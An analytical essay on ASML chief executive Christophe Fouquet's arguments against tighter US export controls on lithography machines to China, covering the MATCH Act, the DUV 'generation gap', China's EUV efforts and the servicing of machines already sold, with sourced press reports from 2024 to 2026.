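The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026 and advanced a version of it. By July its supporters had found a faster way to pass it, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill to which members often attach other measures. Senators planned to amend the Senate version of the defence bill to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website.

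Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. In August three conservative groups, including American Compass, wrote to House leaders asking them to keep the three chip measures in the final text. Semafor, a US news outlet, reported that the White House opposed the measures. The administration was therefore resisting a tougher law on ASML's exports weeks after its commerce secretary had accused the company over EUV.

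Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the Senate's defence bill had passed only the Armed Services Committee. Both chambers must approve the same text before the president can sign it. Stanciuc wrote that support for the MATCH Act grew in November after reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The MATCH Act was still a proposal on 27 November, when EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reported that the Netherlands was still resisting it.

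## Fouquet's arguments about the purpose and limits of export controls

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act mainly because it would force US allies to comply. Fouquet also disputes tighter controls on their merits. He accepts that ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China, so his objections concern DUV machines. In 2024 and early 2025 he mostly questioned American motives, and in 2026 he mostly warned that tighter controls would backfire.

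### Security or trade

On 4 September 2024 Fouquet told a Citi conference in New York that the US-led campaign for export controls had become more "economically motivated". He said the national security case was getting "harder and harder" to make (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*). He hoped that resistance from US allies would eventually produce an "equilibrium" and give the industry some stability.

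He supplied most of the reasoning in pieces that year. Three premises are his own:

- Existing restrictions will already limit China's progress in chipmaking. Sterling reported this from the same New York appearance.
- Much of ASML's business in China is in mature chips, which matter less to national security. "This is very different from AI," he said in London on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *ASML CEO sees US pressure building for more China semiconductor restrictions*.
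- Other countries need those chips. In July he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Europe could not cover half of its own needs, and that there was "no point in stopping someone from producing something you need", as Lim (2024) reported in *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*.

The conclusion that further controls are really trade policy needs two more premises, which he left unstated:

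- Machines that Chinese factories buy for mature chips will not end up making advanced ones.
- If a control does little for security, its purpose must be economic.

Chinese chipmakers have already used immersion machines for advanced chips. SMIC has been making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei for years, and ASML's sales of machines such as the NXT:2000i made this possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*. Fouquet had conceded in New York that Chinese chipmakers could make even more advanced chips with DUV, at ever worse yields. His London remark may well describe what most Chinese factories do with their machines, but it is a weak reason to leave immersion machines uncontrolled, because the same machines can also make advanced chips.

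His argument is stronger for simpler DUV machines and for factories that verifiably make only mature chips. Western governments had begun to complain of Chinese "overcapacity" in these chips, which is a commercial concern. In *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU* (2024), Van Gerven described how restrictions on advanced equipment had helped push Chinese companies towards mature chips, which raised fears that they would flood world markets. Those fears could lead to further limits on lithography machines, in which case the campaign would indeed have become more economic over time.

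It is less clear which American companies would profit from limits on ASML, because it has no American rival in lithography. But FDD Action has appealed for equal treatment of American toolmakers, so at least some supporters of tighter controls have a commercial reason as well as a military one.

But a commercial reason for export controls does not rule out a military one. Two days after Fouquet spoke in New York, Klever gave security as her reason for extending the Dutch licence requirement. The Economist's *ASML's boss has a warning for Europe* (2025) describes the American restrictions as an attempt to thwart China's AI ambitions. Because AI matters to both armies and companies, even a sincere official might struggle to separate the two aims. Knowing an official's motives is also not enough to tell whether a control improves security, which depends on its effects.

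Fouquet's predecessor, Peter Wennink, had a different explanation. He told Dutch radio in July 2024 that people were conducting these discussions "on the basis of ideology" rather than facts or data, Lim reported. That is hard to reconcile with a US government deliberately pursuing its commercial interests. Both men led ASML and dealt with the same restrictions, so their disagreement suggests that the company's leaders had no special insight into what Washington wanted.

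ASML also had an economic motive, since China was its biggest market in much of 2024. This is a reason to check Fouquet's claims, some of which are more credible than others. He is well placed to know what a machine can print and at what yield, but he has no special insight into the motives of American officials.

### Who should decide

Fouquet said at the London conference that the Dutch and other European governments were starting to ask whether restrictions on older equipment were security or trade policy, and whether they worked (Sterling, 2024, *ASML CEO says US pressure for export restrictions will continue*). He welcomed "a more rational discussion" and said of European authorities, "I like to think that they'll do what's right for them."

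In March 2025, Fouquet told The Economist more bluntly that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants" and not take orders from anyone (reported in van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*). He added that Europe's leading companies might leave if they did not get enough support. Van Gerven pointed out that leaving had never been realistic for ASML, which has so many European suppliers, and that Fouquet had recently told Dutch television that the company was extremely likely to stay.

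This argument would apply even if the US government cared only about security, since European governments could still reasonably want to weigh the risks and costs themselves. But they might then choose stricter controls, and the Dutch government did extend its export control list in January 2025, between Fouquet's two interviews.

Europe may also lack the information it needs to decide independently. The Mercator Institute for China Studies argued that European governments rely on the US for much of what they know about China's technological progress, according to Semafor's *US likely to pressure EU for more curbs on China exports* (2024). A government in that position can refuse an American request but will struggle to show that the American assessment is wrong.

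Fouquet correctly predicted that resistance would grow. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Sjoerdsma was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the MATCH Act. On 2 December Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026). Both objected to a foreign parliament making rules for Dutch exports. Their objection is close to what Fouquet told The Economist, but they could hold it without sharing his suspicion that the controls are really about trade.

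### The generation gap

By 2026 Fouquet was talking more about the consequences of export controls. In a September interview with the Financial Times, he accepted that governments had legitimate reasons to restrict some technologies but said that going too far would produce the opposite of what they wanted, according to *Глава ASML предупредил о последствиях чрезмерных ограничений на торговлю* (2026) from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. He said excessive restrictions cause despair, which gives people a huge appetite for speeding up their own development, as Ананьева (2026) reported in *Глава самой дорогой компании ЕС*.

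He repeated the point in November on Future Proof, a programme by the news outlet Semafor. He said export controls should protect very advanced technology but should not leave a country so hopeless that it puts two or three times the effort into building its own. This account comes from *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网.

His alternative is the generation gap, which means keeping the newest machines from China but still selling it older ones. Chinese chipmakers that can buy working equipment have less reason to fund a Chinese replacement. Meanwhile, ASML and its customers elsewhere keep advancing, and China stays behind. The policy fails if the newest machines reach China, so it matters that ASML can account for them. After the US allegation of June 2026, ASML gave officials a list, and press reports counted 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none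 in mainland China, according to 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026).

Fouquet stated these premises for continuing to sell older machines:

- Some advanced technology deserves protection.
- A country that loses all access to foreign machines will work much harder on its own.
- Selling machines more than ten years behind the frontier preserves the gap and leaves room for business.
- ASML has kept close to 100% of the Chinese lithography market for nearly 30 years.

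The argument also relies on two premises that he did not state:

- China will put less effort into its own machines as long as it can buy ASML's older ones.
- A ban on those machines would help China more, by spurring it on, than it would hurt China by taking the machines away.

Calling the gap a "generation" also overstates it. Chinese chipmakers have already made Huawei's Ascend AI chips on DUV machines, so China can still make such chips under the policy, but at a higher cost and in smaller numbers than with EUV.

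### How far behind China is

Fouquet has repeatedly put the gap at a decade or more, but he has not always measured the same thing.

| Date | Interview | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Handelsblatt | China is a decade behind the US in chip technology |
| December 2024 | NRC, a Dutch newspaper | The EUV ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West |
| February 2025 | Podcast of Norges Bank Investment Management | A gap of 10 to 15 years in advanced chip technology |
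| May 2026 | Reuters | DUV machines sold to China use technology from 2015, eight chip generations ago |
| November 2026 | Semafor | Machines sold to China are more than ten years behind the frontier |

The podcast figure is from DIGITIMES's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*, and the May 2026 figure is from Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*.

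Fouquet was estimating what China's chip industry could do in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 he was describing the age of the machines ASML sells there. Because of multipatterning, a machine's age is a poor guide to the chips it can make. His estimates of a 10 to 15 year gap make most sense as a comparison of whole industries, including cost and volume. They are probably too high for the best chip China can make at any price.

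Fouquet's remarks about the NRC estimate also suggest that he thinks export controls can work. He attributed the gap to the EUV ban and added, in Tom's Hardware's machine translation, "That really has an effect." People who want to ban immersion machines could quote him in support.

### Whether a wider ban would backfire

Speaking to Reuters in May 2026, Fouquet compared a cut-off China to a person in a desert with no access to food and asked, "How long does it take you to make your own garden?" He meant that people work quickly when they have to. But the case for a ban depends on how long it would delay China, and a fifteen-year delay is very different from a three-year one.

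China's EUV programme is the best test so far of Fouquet's theory, because China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers working for a Chinese lab had helped to build a prototype, partly by reverse-engineering older machines. This is what the theory predicts. Fouquet also considers the EUV ban effective, and both can be true because a ban can make a country try harder and still leave it far behind for many years. A ban on immersion machines could likewise spur China on and still be worth having. To rule that out, Fouquet would need to show that the extra effort would outweigh the delay.

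He could argue that DUV is different because it is easier to copy. If China would soon have its own machines anyway, a ban would gain little time, and ASML might never win the market back. Tom's Hardware partly supports this, as it was more concerned about China copying ASML's mainstream DUV machines within several years than about a Chinese EUV machine some 15 years away. But it thought China was unlikely to build anything like the NXT:2000i soon, and expected less advanced machines to be much easier to build. The argument is therefore stronger for simple DUV machines than for the best immersion machines, which are the ones in dispute.

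Moolenaar argues the opposite, warning that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry. Chinese engineers can study every machine ASML sells to China, and the EUV prototype gives his warning some support too, since its engineers reportedly learned from older machines.

Gilli and colleagues doubt that studying a machine helps engineers very much. It can help them learn about components faster and reveal some design choices, but it does not give them experience in making thousands of interdependent processes work together, relationships with suppliers, or the ability to maintain the machine and run it at a competitive scale. Their article is about EUV, and these obstacles are presumably smaller for DUV.

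Their analysis also suggests that a ban could help China. If toolmakers learn mainly by trial and error, Chinese toolmakers need chipmakers willing to use their early, unreliable machines. Chipmakers have little reason to do that while they can buy from ASML. A ban would leave them no choice, and Chinese toolmakers would gain the customers they need to improve.

Continued sales would not persuade China's government to give up on self-sufficiency. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, according to Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted in the article, said that China would reach its goal "with or without external blockades". Global Times is state-run and has reason to portray the controls as futile, but Chinese engineers did pursue EUV while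 ASML was selling China billions of euros' worth of DUV machines.

ASML's sales could still affect which machines individual chipmakers buy. Its market share suggests that they buy its machines when they can, and a company trying to fill orders will usually prefer equipment it knows. But if the Chinese government told chipmakers to buy domestic machines, continued sales by ASML would do much less to hold back its Chinese rivals.

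Fouquet's openness may not help, because a Chinese official who hears that ASML's sales are meant to preserve China's disadvantage has a good reason to subsidise a domestic alternative, even while those sales continue. 观察者网 accused him of scheming to keep China dependent on Western equipment by selling it older machines, a hostile description but close to his own account of the policy.

The two sides also focus on different periods. Supporters of the MATCH Act want to limit China's production of AI chips from 2027 onward, and an immersion machine delivered now would add to that production for years. Fouquet is more worried about the competitors that China might eventually create. A ban could reduce China's output of advanced chips in the late 2020s but leave it with stronger toolmakers in the 2030s. Whether that would be worthwhile depends largely on how much the next few years of AI development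 matter compared with the decade after, which people can't judge from expertise in lithography alone.

### Servicing machines already in China

Fouquet also argues that ASML should keep maintaining the machines it has already sold. He told NRC in December 2024 that the US wanted ASML to stop, but that ASML preferred to keep control by doing the work itself. Otherwise Chinese companies would learn to maintain the machines themselves, and sensitive information might leak, according to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag* (2024).

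Factories could plausibly take their machines apart if nobody else would repair them. But ASML's presence is a limited safeguard. The reports about the EUV prototype involved former ASML employees, who have their knowledge regardless of where the company sends its service engineers. Maintenance also keeps yields up, including at factories that make the chips the US most wants to stop China from producing. Fouquet's argument is about protecting ASML's technology, and it leaves open whether that protection is worth the extra Chinese chips.

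### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Fouquet's view of what export controls should cover has changed little. In December 2024 he called the EUV ban effective and wanted to keep servicing older machines in China. He was already arguing for that servicing partly on the grounds that restrictions encourage Chinese companies to do things for themselves. In November 2026 he still accepted controls on the most advanced technology and still wanted to sell China older equipment.

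His reasons for selling to China changed more. In 2024 he presented Chinese factories as suppliers of ordinary chips that the world needed. He told Handelsblatt it was "not acceptable" to make manufacturing harder for China without creating alternatives. By late 2026 he was presenting sales as a way to keep China behind. This argument is more likely to persuade American officials, who want China to remain behind and are unlikely to be moved by a complaint about their motives.

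It also weakens his earlier complaint about American controls. Keeping nearly all of China's lithography market in Western hands is an economic aim, and ASML benefits most from it. If Fouquet thinks this aim can also serve Western security, he can hardly object to the controls merely because they have an economic purpose.

Fouquet's acceptance of the EUV ban currently costs ASML little, because the company has never sold EUV machines in China and customers elsewhere want more machines than it can build. A ban on immersion machines would take away business it already has in China.
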